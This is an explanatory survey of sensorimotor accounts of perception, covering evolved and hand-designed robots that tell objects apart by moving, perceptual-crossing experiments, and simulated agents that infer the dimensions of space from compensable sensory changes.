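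### Perceiving while keeping still

An obvious objection is that people see, hear and feel things when they aren't moving. Someone can recognise a picture that appears for a fraction of a second, and a paralysed person can watch television. People also have vivid visual experiences while dreaming.

O'Regan and Noë argue that perceiving requires knowledge of what movement would do, not movement itself. On their view, a paralysed person can see as long as they once had some control over their visual input. They accept that brain activity alone can produce a dream, since the dreamer's brain still holds this knowledge. But they expect dreams to be less stable than waking sight, because the dreamer cannot check the outside world. They mention a dream researcher's report that the writing on a dreamed sign changes every time the dreamer looks at it.

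This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to refute. Perception now depends only on the perceiver's readiness for self-caused change, and an experimenter can stop a person's movements but not their expectations about movement. Some later writers make a stronger claim. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, write that "to perceive is to act", and perception without movement is a more serious problem for them unless they count shifts of attention as action.

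A related difficulty is that people can have a skill without using it. People in dreamless sleep still know how their eye movements would change what they see, but they see nothing. O'Regan and Noë therefore hold that people perceive only while they are using this skill. They compare this to a missile that stores programs for following many kinds of aircraft but runs only the one for the aircraft it is chasing.

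But it's less clear what knowledge a person who is sitting still would be exercising. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the perceiver implicitly assumes the input would change in the usual way if they moved. This is close to a forward model, and O'Regan and Noë grant that the brain must represent the laws relating movement to input in some way. On this reading, they disagree with von Holst and Mittelstaedt less about whether the brain predicts self-caused change than about what the prediction is for.

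Buhrmann and colleagues prefer to explain perceptual skill without stored knowledge. They point out that nothing in their agent's network represents the rules it exploits. The agent's skill consists in how its current state inclines it to move next, and they suggest that human mastery might be similar. They contrast this with the view that people must use acquired knowledge to experience an object's hidden side as present. Their simulation can't show which view is right for a motionless perceiver, because their agent has no input when it stops. Pak calls the ability to turn a constraint into a habit *attunement*, which leaves open whether the ability is a form of knowledge.

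The kitten results could all be correct and still concern only learning. Animals may need to move to set up their visual system, which then works by processing images internally, much as a person needs a teacher to learn to read but not to read afterwards. Held's experiments can't rule this out, because they measured how animals and people acquire or readjust a skill.

The theory's supporters have also found learning difficult to explain. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014) say in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* that the theory had mostly not addressed how sensorimotor skills change, and they turned to the work of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget to explain these changes.

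Evidence about perception itself has to come from people who have already learned to see. O'Regan and Noë compare someone who has just put on view-reversing goggles with someone who has worn them long enough to adapt. The same movements change both people's input in the same way, yet their experiences differ, so experience doesn't depend on the input alone. But a critic can say that adaptation changed how the brain processes images.

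An experiment Mark Wexler published in 2003 is harder to explain as an effect of learning. He showed people ambiguous moving patterns. The same pattern looked different to people who moved their own heads than to people who were moved by an experimenter or who pushed themselves by hand in a wheelchair. Wexler concluded that the details of the motor command affect how people see space. This is good evidence that self-caused movement contributes to perception as it happens, at least when an image is ambiguous. It doesn't show that perceiving consists in mastery of sensorimotor rules, since a brain that builds an internal picture could also use the motor command to choose between interpretations.

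### Is a motor's own noise a sensorimotor contingency?

Motor-driven interference is a lawful relation between acting and sensing, so it fits the definition of a sensorimotor contingency. When the light-sensing robot speeds up a motor, the interference raises its reading by the same amount in a dark room as in a room full of lamps. A robot could master this rule perfectly and learn something about its motors but nothing about where it is. The closest human equivalent in O'Regan and Noë's account is the blink, which blanks out the image whatever the person is looking at, and so reveals something about the eye.

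The two marks of sensory experience, bodiliness and grabbiness, give the same result. In the dark, the robot's readings have bodiliness because they change whenever the motors do, but they lack grabbiness because no outside event can alter them. If bodiliness were the only mark, a robot sensing only its own motors would seem to be in contact with the world.

In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, the interference belongs to the sensorimotor environment because it depends on the robot's body and not on what its network does. It can also become part of a coordination, as when the robot that evolved with squared interference came to rely on its own noise to reach the lamp. A contingency can therefore be part of a skilled pattern even if it carries no information about the surroundings.

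The interference a robot causes by moving becomes informative when the surroundings affect it. For example, the floor affects the sound of a robot's footsteps, so one rule relates movement to sound on tile and another does on carpet. On O'Regan and Noë's account, hearing the difference between the floors would consist in using mastery of both rules.

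## How do simulated robots tell objects apart by moving?

Simulated robots can tell objects apart by moving in ways that have different results for different objects. A robot that circles objects turns faster around a thin post than around a thick one, so it can judge an object's size from the speed of its own wheels. Other robots follow a few turning rules that keep them beside a cylinder but steer them away from a wall, without ever identifying the object. Researchers have found such strategies in simulation and on small physical robots, though with only a few kinds of object and very simple sensors.

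### When different objects look the same

An infrared sensor sends out light and measures how much comes back. A small post nearby and a wall further away can reflect the same amount, so the sensor gives the same reading for both. The post also gives different readings depending on how far away it is and which way the robot faces. Roboticists call this problem *perceptual aliasing*. The ambiguity here comes from having a few crude sensors, whereas in Garner and Egbert's light-sensing robot it came from the motors adding directly to the readings.

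Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, illustrate the problem with an experiment by the roboticist Stefano Nolfi. He used a Khepera, a wheeled robot about 5 centimetres across that can sense objects up to about 5 centimetres away. He placed it in front of a wall and in front of a small cylinder, and recorded the readings from its six infrared sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances. He then trained neural networks to identify the object from a single set of readings.

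The simplest network got 22% of the patterns right. A middle layer of four neurons raised this to 35%, and four more neurons didn't help. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two objects, so a position probably counted only if the network got both objects right there. Pfeifer and Scheier's single map of the positions where each network succeeded also suggests this. Some failures were unavoidable because the robot can't sense what is behind it or out of range, but the networks also failed at some positions very close to the objects.

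Pfeifer and Scheier explain the difficulty with a puzzle from Clark and Thornton. A learner sees pairs of numbers, and the right answer is "yes" if the numbers differ by exactly 1. The pairs (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 1) are "yes", while (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 1) are "no". The first number alone doesn't help, because the answer is "yes" half the time whatever that number is. The second helps only a little. But the learner can easily find the answer by subtracting one number from the other.

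A designer could build this kind of step into the network. Pfeifer and Scheier argue that a robot can often get the same benefit by moving, because its movements change the data before the network receives it.

### Staying beside a cylinder

Nolfi then let the robot move. He started with 100 random networks that connected the sensors to the wheels, and scored each one by how long it kept the robot within 8 centimetres of the cylinder. A genetic algorithm made five copies of each of the best 20, with random changes, and repeated this for 100 generations. The networks evolved in simulation, using readings recorded from the real sensors, and Nolfi then tested them on the physical robot.

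When they reached the cylinder, the evolved robots all kept moving back and forth and slightly left and right in front of it, within a narrow range of angles and distances. For a typical robot, this range included some positions where the trained networks had failed, so the robot wasn't simply moving to positions that made the cylinder easy to classify.

Nolfi, in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System*, explains how this works in a later version of the experiment, with an arena of 60 by 35 centimetres. The robot's behaviour roughly follows four rules:

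- If the right sensors detect something, turn left.
- If the left sensors detect something, turn right.
- If the front sensors detect something, move back.
- If the front sensors detect nothing, move forwards.

Near a cylinder, a left turn changes the robot's position so that its next sensor reading triggers a right turn, which leads to another left turn, so the robot stays beside the cylinder. Near a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that triggers another left turn, so the robot keeps turning until it faces away and drives off.

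Cylinders and walls don't appear in the rules, and the robot has no memory. According to the Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma, a simple network with one input for each of the robot's eight sensors is enough. However, the rules don't set how sharply the robot turns for a given reading, and Nolfi notes that small differences in turning can build up until the robot no longer stays beside the cylinder.

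The comparison is a little unfair to the trained networks, which had to classify an object from one reading. The moving robot had hundreds of readings, so it could still succeed after responding wrongly to some of them. It also never had to report what it had found. To signal a cylinder by flashing a lamp, it would need an additional mechanism, such as a way of detecting that it had been in the same place for a while.

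Evolved networks without a middle layer did better on average than those with one. Nolfi suggests this may be because a larger network gives the genetic algorithm more parameters to search through, so the experiment doesn't show that internal processing is useless.

In *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (2002), Nolfi lists several ways an agent without memory can get around aliasing. It can seek out readings that are unambiguous, or at least overlap less. It can also behave in a way that makes a reading more informative. For example, if a robot always keeps walls on its right, an obstacle on its left is probably something else.

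### Judging size from the wheels

Pfeifer and Scheier designed their robot's behaviour by hand. The robot, a Khepera with a gripper, had to bring small cylinders, 1.5 centimetres across, to a home base and leave large ones, 4 centimetres across, where they were. Each of its eight infrared sensors had about a thousand possible readings, which makes about 10²⁴ combinations, and the readings for the two sizes of cylinder overlapped.

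Three simple processes run all the time in the robot. One drives it forwards, one turns it away from obstacles, and one turns it slightly towards anything at its side. Together they make the robot circle the objects it meets by following their edges.

Some geometry shows why this reveals the object's size. If the robot's wheels are a distance $L$ apart and it drives at speed $v$ around a circle of radius $R$, the outer wheel has to run faster than the inner one by

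$$v_{\text{outer}} - v_{\text{inner}} = \frac{L\,v}{R}.$$

Suppose the robot's wheels are 5 centimetres apart and it circles an object at 4 centimetres per second, staying 1 centimetre away. The radius of its path is the object's radius plus the gap plus its own radius of 2.5 centimetres. The path's radius is 4.25 centimetres for a small cylinder and 5.5 for a large one, so the wheel speeds differ by about 4.7 centimetres per second around the small one and 3.6 around the large one.

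The wheel speeds indicate a cylinder's size only if the robot keeps the same distance from every cylinder. If it stayed 2.25 centimetres from a small cylinder, it would follow the same path as it does 1 centimetre from a large one. The robot therefore also needs its side sensors, which it uses to follow the edge and whose readings change very little as it circles.

This robot uses its motor speeds as a measurement of the cylinder, whereas an electric fish's brain uses motor signals to cancel self-caused input. The speeds depend on the cylinder because it affects the sensors, which control the wheels. If the robot drove in a circle of fixed size whatever it sensed, its wheel speeds would carry no information about the cylinder.

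Pfeifer and Scheier also measured how much simpler the sensor data became. They used a statistical test to estimate how many independent patterns were needed to explain the variation in six infrared sensors, apart from noise. The estimate was four for readings from random positions around an object, two for readings taken while the robot approached an object, and one for readings taken while it circled.

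But fewer sensory patterns don't always make objects easier to tell apart. A robot facing an empty room would receive very simple data and learn nothing about the objects. Circling an object helps because it removes the variation caused by viewing angle but keeps the difference in size.

The robot still had to learn which size to collect. Picking up a small cylinder acted as a reward, strengthening whatever the robot had done just before. Large cylinders were too heavy to lift, so they gave no reward. At first the robot tried to pick up everything, but later it left the large cylinders alone.

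### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) gives one of the most detailed explanations of how a moving agent tells objects apart. Beer simulated an agent that slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. The agent has to end up under circles and well away from diamonds. The circles are 30 units wide, and the diamonds, with sides of 30 units, are about 42 units wide.

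The agent senses objects with seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees, each measuring the distance to whatever it hits. The rays feed a CTRNN, the same kind of network as Garner and Egbert's, with five neurons in the middle and two that control the motors. Of 14 runs of a genetic algorithm with slightly different settings, seven produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent averaged 97.08% on 10,000 random trials.

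Aliasing is a problem here too. Suppose the rays are 5 degrees apart and an object is 100 units above the agent. If it is directly overhead, a circle blocks three rays and a diamond blocks five. If it is 5 units to one side, either shape blocks the same four rays, and the distances along them differ by no more than about 4 units between the two shapes.

The best agent first moves roughly under the object, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. As a circle falls, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops under it. The agent starts in much the same way under a diamond, but instead of turning back a second time, it pauses and then moves further away.

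To explain the agent's sweeps, Beer worked out how fast the agent would eventually move if an object stayed at a given position relative to it. For some positions, the agent would move towards the object, and for others, it would move away. If the object was in an area directly above the agent, it would stop. But the neurons take time to respond, so the agent overshoots the object, turns back and overshoots again, which produces the sweeps. When Beer made the middle neurons respond faster, the agent did much worse.

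A circle eventually enters the stopping area when the agent's network has too little momentum left to keep it moving, so the agent stays under the circle. A diamond is wider and blocks the outer rays from further away, so the positions that make the agent move away extend higher up, and the agent leaves before it can settle.

Beer tested this explanation by briefly cutting one connection in the network during the agent's last sweep under a circle. As he expected, the agent swept past the circle instead of stopping.

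The agent mostly relies on an object's width. When Beer added the corners of a diamond to a circle one at a time, a corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the shape, but the corner pointing at the agent made little difference. The agent generally caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided wider ones.

But the agent also caught many objects about 40 units wide, which are almost as wide as a diamond. Beer proposed that these objects enter the stopping area during an earlier sweep, so the agent gets stuck under them. He predicted that the same thing would happen at two greater widths, and it did. So the agent moves in a way that suits the two shapes it evolved with, rather than measuring an object's width and comparing it with a limit. It can fail badly with shapes it has never met.

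There is also no clear moment when the agent decides. Beer swapped circles for diamonds as they fell and checked which shape the agent responded to. The agent seemed to commit to one response and then switch several times, and it settled on a response only when it had almost finished carrying it out. When he held objects still 50 units away, the agent centred itself under the diamond and avoided the circle, the opposite of what it evolved to do. Beer writes that the network alone doesn't really "know" the difference between the shapes.

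The task may not have needed all this movement. On the same assumption about the rays, an agent that had centred itself under an object 100 units away could identify it just by counting the blocked rays. The best agent used a different strategy, but it is the only one Beer analysed in detail, and he says it has yet to be compared with other successful agents.

### Remembering with the body

Sometimes an agent has to compare an object with one that is no longer there. *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk by Beer listed by the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, describes a task like this that he studied with Paul Williams. Two objects of different sizes fall one after the other, and the agent has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. Some of the evolved agents relied heavily on their bodies to do this,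 while others hardly did.

An agent can use its body as a memory by moving to a position that depends on the size of the first object. For example, it could move 1 unit to the right for every unit of the object's width. Its position then affects its view of the second object as that object falls, so the first object's size still affects what the agent senses. The robot that Beer and Williams described in 2015 likewise kept its cue outside its network, except when it was unable to move while the cue was present.

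Such a memory is easy to disrupt. If a gust of wind pushed the agent 3 units to the right, the agent would remember an object 3 units wider than the one it saw. Storing the size in the network would avoid this, but the network would then have to keep its activity steady until the second object arrived.

Nolfi describes a robot that follows the walls of a small maze and has to recognise the place where it earlier found a black disk. Many places look alike to its sensors, but because it always follows the same route, the readings come in the same order and last about the same time on every lap. Two slow neurons in its network drift towards a different resting state for each kind of reading but never quite reach it, so their activity depends on which readings came before, and the robot can use it to recognise roughly where it is.

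In *Perception through Visuomotor Anticipation in a Mobile Robot*, Heiko Hoffmann points out that the circling robot and others like it have to move to perceive, whereas people can recognise things while sitting still. He let a four-wheeled robot drive around among bricks and trained it to predict its next camera image from the current image and its wheel speeds. The robot could then stand still and simulate moving, starting from a single image.

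To judge how far away an obstacle was, Hoffmann's robot imagined driving forwards at 5 centimetres per second, predicting an image every 2 seconds, and counted the steps until it would hit the obstacle. To find out whether a group of bricks formed a dead end, it imagined trying to get through. The predicted images became too noisy after a few steps, so Hoffmann had to clean up each image before predicting the next. The robot had to move to learn its forward model, but could then use the model to perceive obstacles without moving.

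### Finding another person by touch

In the experiments described so far, the objects did not respond to the agent. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart designed an experiment, called *perceptual crossing*, in which one of the objects is another person. Two blindfolded people sit apart, and each uses a mouse to move along the same invisible line, whose ends join to form a loop. Whenever they touch something on the line, they feel a tap on the finger.

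Each person can meet three things: their partner, a copy that stays a fixed distance from the partner as the partner moves, and an object that never moves. All three produce the same tap, but the partner feels nothing when someone touches the copy. Each person's task is to click the mouse when they meet their partner.

People did this fairly well. About two thirds of their clicks were on the partner, just under a quarter were on the copy and about a tenth were on the fixed object. But they were about as likely to click after a tap from the copy as after a tap from the partner. They clicked on the partner more often mainly because they met the partner more often.

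This happens because people tend to turn back when they touch something. If two people touch each other, both feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting. If someone touches the copy and turns back, the partner has felt nothing and moves on, taking the copy along. So the two people's movements keep them together, even if neither can tell a partner from a copy by touch.

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2008) evolved simulated agents for the same situation and found that the agents had more trouble telling the partner from the fixed object than from the copy. An agent that keeps turning back to a fixed object feels a regular series of taps, much as it does when it and a partner keep crossing each other. The agent's own movements cause all of the taps from the fixed object, but when it meets a partner, each agent's movements also affect when the other turns back.

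The remaining difference is how long each touch lasts. Suppose an agent moves at 10 units per second and touches an object over a distance of 4 units. The touch lasts 0.4 seconds if the object is still, but only 0.2 seconds if it is a partner coming the other way at the same speed, so the partner seems half as wide. An agent moving at a steady speed can use this difference to tell a partner from a still object, but it can't tell the partner from the copy by this difference alone, since both move at the same speed.

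Di Paolo and his colleagues concluded that recognising a partner depends on the interaction between the two agents and can't be explained by what either does alone. That seems right for telling a partner from its copy. But the interaction stays stable only because each agent turns back when it feels a touch, which it does by itself.

### Measuring what coordination adds

If coordinated movement makes sensory data easier to use, the effect should be measurable without looking at any particular task. In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) tried to measure it in three robots. Roboto is a small humanoid that stays in one place and tracks a red ball on the end of its own arm. Strider walks on four legs among red and blue cubes. Madame, the only simulated robot, drives on two wheels among floating red spheres. All three use the same kind of vision system,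 which points the camera at whichever colour currently matters most.

Lungarella and Sporns compared normal tracking with a condition in which the robot followed motor commands recorded earlier. The camera moved in the same way overall, but its movements no longer depended on what it was currently seeing. Any difference between the two conditions is therefore due to the connection between seeing and moving.

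During normal tracking, Roboto's data changed near the centre of its view in four ways:

| Quantity | What it measures | With coordinated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How unpredictable a single pixel is | Falls |
| Mutual information | How much one pixel reveals about another | Rises |
| Integration | How strongly a whole group of pixels depend on one another | Rises |
| Complexity | How far a group of pixels combines variety with dependence on one another | Rises |

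All of these effects were much weaker with the recorded commands. Strider showed very similar patterns.

It may seem odd that entropy falls while mutual information rises. But a robot that follows a red ball keeps it near the centre of the image, so the pixels there are usually red, which makes each one more predictable. When the ball slips to one side, neighbouring pixels change together. Mutual information measures this connection:

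$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ are the entropies of two pixels and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. Two pixels that are each red half the time have an entropy of 1 bit each. If they always match, the pair also has 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If they vary independently, the pair has 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

Lungarella and Sporns also used *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the past of one signal helps predict another, beyond what the second signal's own past reveals. In Roboto, it was positive in both directions between the image and the motors. With the recorded commands, it almost disappeared from the image to the motors. A little remained from the motors to the image because turning the head still shifted the scene, but these shifts no longer had anything to do with following the ball.

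The flow of information also depended on how often the arm jerked the ball to a new place, forcing the head to catch up. When this happened every 5 time steps, the flow from image to motors peaked at 0.29 bits. When it happened every 100 steps, the peak was 0.05 bits. When the ball never moved, there was no flow, because a head aimed exactly at a still ball has nothing to correct.

For Strider, red cubes were rewarding at first, and the information flow from the red parts of the image to the head peaked at 0.449 bits. After the experimenters switched the reward to blue, the flow from red fell and the flow from blue rose to a peak of 0.412 bits. In Madame, which had a simulated eye, packing more of the eye's light receptors into the centre increased the flow in both directions.

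These measurements fit well with what Pfeifer and Scheier found when their robot circled cylinders, but they don't test whether a robot can recognise anything, because the designers had programmed Roboto and Madame to look for red. Lungarella and Sporns also caution that transfer entropy can't prove cause and effect by itself, since something hidden may drive both signals. Their comparison with recorded commands matters for that reason.

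### What carries over to larger worlds

A robot with a camera probably wouldn't need to move to recognise these shapes. A modern image-recognition network can easily tell a wall from a cylinder, or a circle from a diamond, in a single picture from an ordinary camera. Nolfi's and Beer's robots had to move partly because Nolfi's had only six to eight infrared sensors and Beer's had only seven rays.

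Aliasing remains a problem for properties that a picture doesn't show. A full box and an empty one can look the same but differ in weight, and Pfeifer and Scheier's robot found out which cylinders were too heavy by trying to pick them up. The same problem occurs with touch, because a hand feels only a small part of an object at a time. In *Active categorical perception in an evolved anthropomorphic robotic arm*, Tuci, Massera and Nolfi studied a simulated arm that has to tell spheres from ellipsoids using coarse touch sensors. Similarly, no single touch in the perceptual crossing experiment can show whether the other party is responding.

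Behaviour should also affect training data in other agents, since any agent that learns from its own experience partly chooses that experience. Nunes and colleagues had to start with random movement because their agent's goal-directed movements weren't varied enough to learn from. Pfeifer and Scheier's robot instead benefited from regular movement, which removed irrelevant variation. An agent may need varied movement to learn what its actions do and regular movement to compare objects, but these small experiments don't show how it should divide its time between the two.

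It's also unclear how often evolution or learning would find such strategies in a richer world. Beer's agent only had to tell apart two shapes that always fell at the same speed, yet half of his 14 runs failed to reach 90%. Lungarella and Sporns used more realistic robots, but wrote the object-tracking rules by hand. Someone could test this by training the same learning agent twice on many kinds of object, once with control of its own camera and once with camera movements recorded from another agent. They could then compare how well it recognises new objects after each kind of training.

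## Can an agent discover space by comparing its own effects with outside changes?

Simulated agents can discover some basic facts about space this way. A virtual rat's head, given no information about what its sensors and motors were, found that it could move as a solid whole in six independent ways, the right number for three-dimensional space. Later agents learned to recognise the same movement in different surroundings, or built a map of the places their sensors could reach. Each agent looked for changes in its input that either it or the world could cause. But the agents also needed periods when the world held still, which their designers usually provided.

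### Changes that an agent can undo

The idea comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who asked around 1900 how a mind that knew no geometry could arrive at the idea of space. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, explain his answer with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre away, its image on the retina changes, but the person looking at it can walk a metre in the same direction and get the original image back. If the ball turns blue, walking will not make it look red again.

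Poincaré called an outside change that a person can undo by moving a change of position, and one they can't undo this way a change of state. In *Science and Hypothesis*, he says that someone without geometry couldn't predict which changes they can undo and would have to find out by trying. Solid objects matter most for this because they often move without changing shape, and a person can then undo the change by moving their whole body in the same way. In *L'espace et ses trois dimensions* (1903), Poincaré also argued that anyone explaining why space has three dimensions should study movement rather than vision.

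A *compensable change* is a sensory change that the environment causes and the agent can undo by moving, or one that the agent causes by moving and the environment can undo. Suppose an agent and a lamp are on a straight track, and the agent has three light sensors in a row, 1 unit apart. Each sensor's reading is the lamp's brightness divided by the square of its distance from the lamp. If the brightness is 144 and the sensors are 2, 3 and 4 units from the lamp, they read 36, 16 and 9. If the lamp moves 1 unit further away, the readings fall to 16, 9 and 5.76, and the agent can restore all three by moving 1 unit towards the lamp.

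If the lamp doubles in brightness instead, the readings rise to 72, 32 and 18. The agent can bring the first reading back to 36 by backing away 0.83 units, but the other two will then be about 19.7 and 12.4 instead of 16 and 9. No position restores all three, so this change isn't compensable. An agent with only one sensor could restore its reading by backing away, so it couldn't tell a brighter lamp from a nearer one. The agent therefore needs enough sensors to notice when it has only partly undone a change.

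### Counting the shared changes

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure that a simulated organism can carry out without knowing what any of its signals mean. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later implementation, sets out the steps:

1. The agent holds still while the world changes, and ignores any signal that stays the same. Such signals, like the angle of a joint, report only on its own body.
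2. The agent moves while the world holds still, and counts the independent ways in which its remaining signals change. This number is $p$.
3. The agent holds still while the world changes, and counts again. This number is $e$.
4. The agent counts once more while it and the world both change. This number is $b$.
5. The number of independent changes that the agent and the world can both cause is

$$d = p + e - b.$$

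Two signals that always change together count as one independent change. On the track, the agent can only move back and forth, so $p = 1$. The lamp can move along the track and change its brightness, so $e = 2$. When the agent and the lamp both change, the agent's movement adds no further independent change, because a small step towards the lamp has the same effect on the signals as the lamp moving a small step closer. So $b = 2$ and $d = 1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, which matches the track's one dimension.

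The subtraction works like counting the people who belong to two clubs. If one club has 14 members, the other has 27, and together they have 35 different people, then 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 people belong to both.

### The virtual rat

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues got the same numbers from a simulated rat's head in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*. Nine light sources made up its surroundings. The rat had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, a sound sensor in each ear and four whiskers on each side, which stuck to any source they touched. The simulation combined these 90 signals into 300 new ones using random weights.

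The motor signals were just as scrambled. The algorithm sent out 300 of them, and the simulation combined them into 16 controls. Six controls set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had three more for its direction and two for its pupil and eyelids. The algorithm was not told what any of its outputs controlled, or which of its 300 inputs came from an eye or a whisker.

The algorithm counted independent changes using singular value decomposition, which breaks a set of changes into separate patterns and ranks them by size. The real patterns are those ranked before the sizes drop sharply to almost nothing.

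- When only the rat moved, there were 14 patterns. There were 16 controls, but an eye's pupil and eyelids both change only how much light gets in, so they count as one.
- When only the sources moved, there were 27, because each of the nine could move in three directions.
- When the algorithm combined the two sets, there were 35.

So $d = 14 + 27 - 35 = 6$. A solid object in three dimensions can slide in three directions and turn about three axes, which makes six.

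Each of the other changes can be produced only by the rat or only by the sources. If the rat turns one eye, the view from that eye changes while the other eye, the ears and the whiskers sense the same things as before, and no movement of the sources would do that. The directions of the eyes account for six of the changes only the rat can produce, and the amount of light entering each eye accounts for two more. The other 21 are movements of the sources relative to one another, which the rat can't imitate by moving its head. Adding these 8 and 21 to the 6 changes that both can produce gives 35.

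In a space of $n$ dimensions, a solid object can move in $n(n+1)/2$ independent ways, which is 1 on a line, 3 on a plane, 6 in ordinary space and 10 in four dimensions. An agent that knew this formula could conclude from a count of six that its space is three-dimensional. But the algorithm found only that the rat and the world share six kinds of change, and the count doesn't show that all six are movements.

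The algorithm also found the motor commands that produce the six shared changes. Random commands moved the rat's head, eyes and eyelids without coordination, while these commands moved the whole head as a rigid object. Each command produced an arbitrary mixture of sliding and turning.

One way to separate sliding from turning is to change the order of the movements. Stepping forwards and then left takes you to the same place as stepping left and then forwards. But tipping a book towards you and then spinning it a quarter turn on the table leaves it in a different position from spinning it first and then tipping it. Philipona and colleagues were still working on this step when they published. *Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents* (2020) later studied the related question of whether the order of an agent's actions affects what it senses.

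### Why the encoding doesn't matter

The random mixing of signals doesn't affect the answer, because compensation depends only on whether an input is the same as an earlier one. Suppose a second agent on the track receives the square roots of the three readings in a different order, so it gets 3, 6 and 4 instead of 36, 16 and 9. If the lamp moves and the agent follows it, the agent will get 3, 6 and 4 again. As long as the encoding keeps different inputs different, two encoded inputs will match only when the original inputs do.

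Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor of unknown type in a world with a single lamp. The reading at any given place depends on how the sensor works, but any such sensor gives equal readings at all points the same distance from the lamp, so that equality is a fact about the world.

A smooth, reversible encoding also preserves the counts. It can change what each pattern of change looks like, but it can't merge two independent patterns or add a new one, so the rat's 300 inputs still showed only 14 independent changes when it moved. The simulation mixed the signals by weighted sums, but the mathematical argument also covers more complicated encodings.

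An encoding that loses information can change the answer. If the sensors on the track couldn't read above 5, all three would read 5 when the lamp was 2, 3 and 4 units away, and would still read 5 after a small movement. The agent would find $p = 0$ and $e = 0$, and conclude that it had no space to move in.

Motor-driven interference can also undermine the argument, which assumes that a reading depends only on the current positions of the body and the surroundings. If the interference depends only on a motor's current speed, the agent can avoid it by comparing readings only when it has stopped. This wouldn't help against the wave interference in Garner and Egbert's simulation, which also depends on the motor's past activity. A robot could follow a lamp exactly and still get a different reading at the end, so it might not recognise that it had undone the change caused by the lamp's movement.

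### What the agent needs to know already

The procedure requires the agent to sample some periods when only it moves and others when only the world does. Keeping itself still is fairly easy, because the agent can stop sending motor commands, as Wilkins and Stathis's agents do when they take the null action. But it has no signal for when the world is still.

If the rat's light sources move while it is measuring the effects of its own movements, it will count all 35 changes as its own, and the formula will give $35 + 27 - 35 = 27$. Every possible movement of the sources would then seem to be something the rat could cause or undo. So the procedure can't be an agent's first way of telling its own effects from outside ones, because it assumes part of that distinction and uses it to find something more specific.

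Le Clec'H, Gas and O'Regan (2016), in *Acquisition of a space representation by a naive agent from sensorimotor invariance*, propose a way for the agent to check whether the world changed while it moved. Their simulated agent has a foot that moves its body and a retina that slides inside the body. The agent moves its foot, then makes exactly the opposite movement. If its original input doesn't return, the world must have changed, and the agent discards the trial.

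The check should catch most outside changes, but it would miss, for example, a branch that sways out and back while the agent steps out and back. The check also needs movements that the agent can reverse exactly and that don't alter the world. If the agent kicks a ball as it steps forwards, stepping back won't return the ball to its place.

Le Clec'H and colleagues' agent learned to identify sideways and forward shifts of its surroundings from the movements that undid them. It made no errors on 1,000 random shifts of the sizes it had practised. When the experimenters also stretched the pattern of lights or added noise to it, the agent's estimates of the shift were wrong by about 1.6 to 1.7 units on average. The agent also needed enough sensors. With a single lamp, an agent with one light-sensitive cell made large errors even on shifts it had practised, while three cells were enough to remove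 the errors. The agent could also combine its records of two shifts to work out the result of one following the other.

The rat's result is also limited because it describes only small changes around one posture in one arrangement of the sources. A robot in a ring-shaped corridor and a robot in an endless straight one would both find one dimension, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't reveal a space's overall shape. Philipona and colleagues worked out mathematically how an agent could extend its result beyond these small changes, but they didn't simulate that extension.

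The 2003 version also needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy" to estimate its first count, according to Philipona and colleagues. They describe the version they used on the rat as much more stable. It measured how quickly the signals changed over time, and repeatedly refined its choice of which movements and signals to measure. But the rat's body still responded instantly to every command, unlike Stoytchev's physical robot.

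### Too many dimensions, or too few

An agent may also count a change as spatial when a physicist wouldn't. The Neurorobotics Project's documentation gives the example of a light that becomes twice as bright, which an eye can undo by letting in half as much light. The rat could do this, but its light sources never changed in brightness. If they had all brightened and dimmed together, with nothing else affected, $e$ would have been 28. The combined count would have stayed at 35, because the rat could already cause the same change with its pupils, and the formula would have given 7.

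Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, accept that an agent that can adjust its own sensitivity to match the light will treat brightness as an extra dimension of space. They say this is useful for the agent even though an outside observer would call it wrong. An agent can also find too few dimensions. If it can move only in a plane, it will treat an object's movement out of that plane as a change in the object itself. The paper compares this with the way people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a three-dimensional shape that keeps changing.

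Terekhov and O'Regan go further and describe an agent that finds a space where there isn't one. It lives in a world of continuous musical notes and has a single hair cell, which vibrates most strongly when a note matches the cell's natural frequency. The agent can't move, but it can change that frequency by stiffening or loosening the cell.

If a chord shifts up by some interval, the agent can raise the cell's frequency by the same interval and feel the same vibration as before. The agent can therefore compensate for a change of key, and can build a "space" in which notes are objects and a change in pitch is a movement. Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that the idea of space doesn't require physical space to exist.

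The example shows that finding compensable changes doesn't prove that there is a physical space. It gives little reason to doubt that people live in one, since people's compensable changes agree across sight, touch and hearing, and physical space is a simple explanation for this. But this agreement is additional evidence that the count doesn't include.

### Recognising a movement in different surroundings

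Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* that an agent can know the number of dimensions of its space without having a notion of space. For example, it might know that its space has three dimensions and still not recognise that a cup and a chair have moved the same distance.

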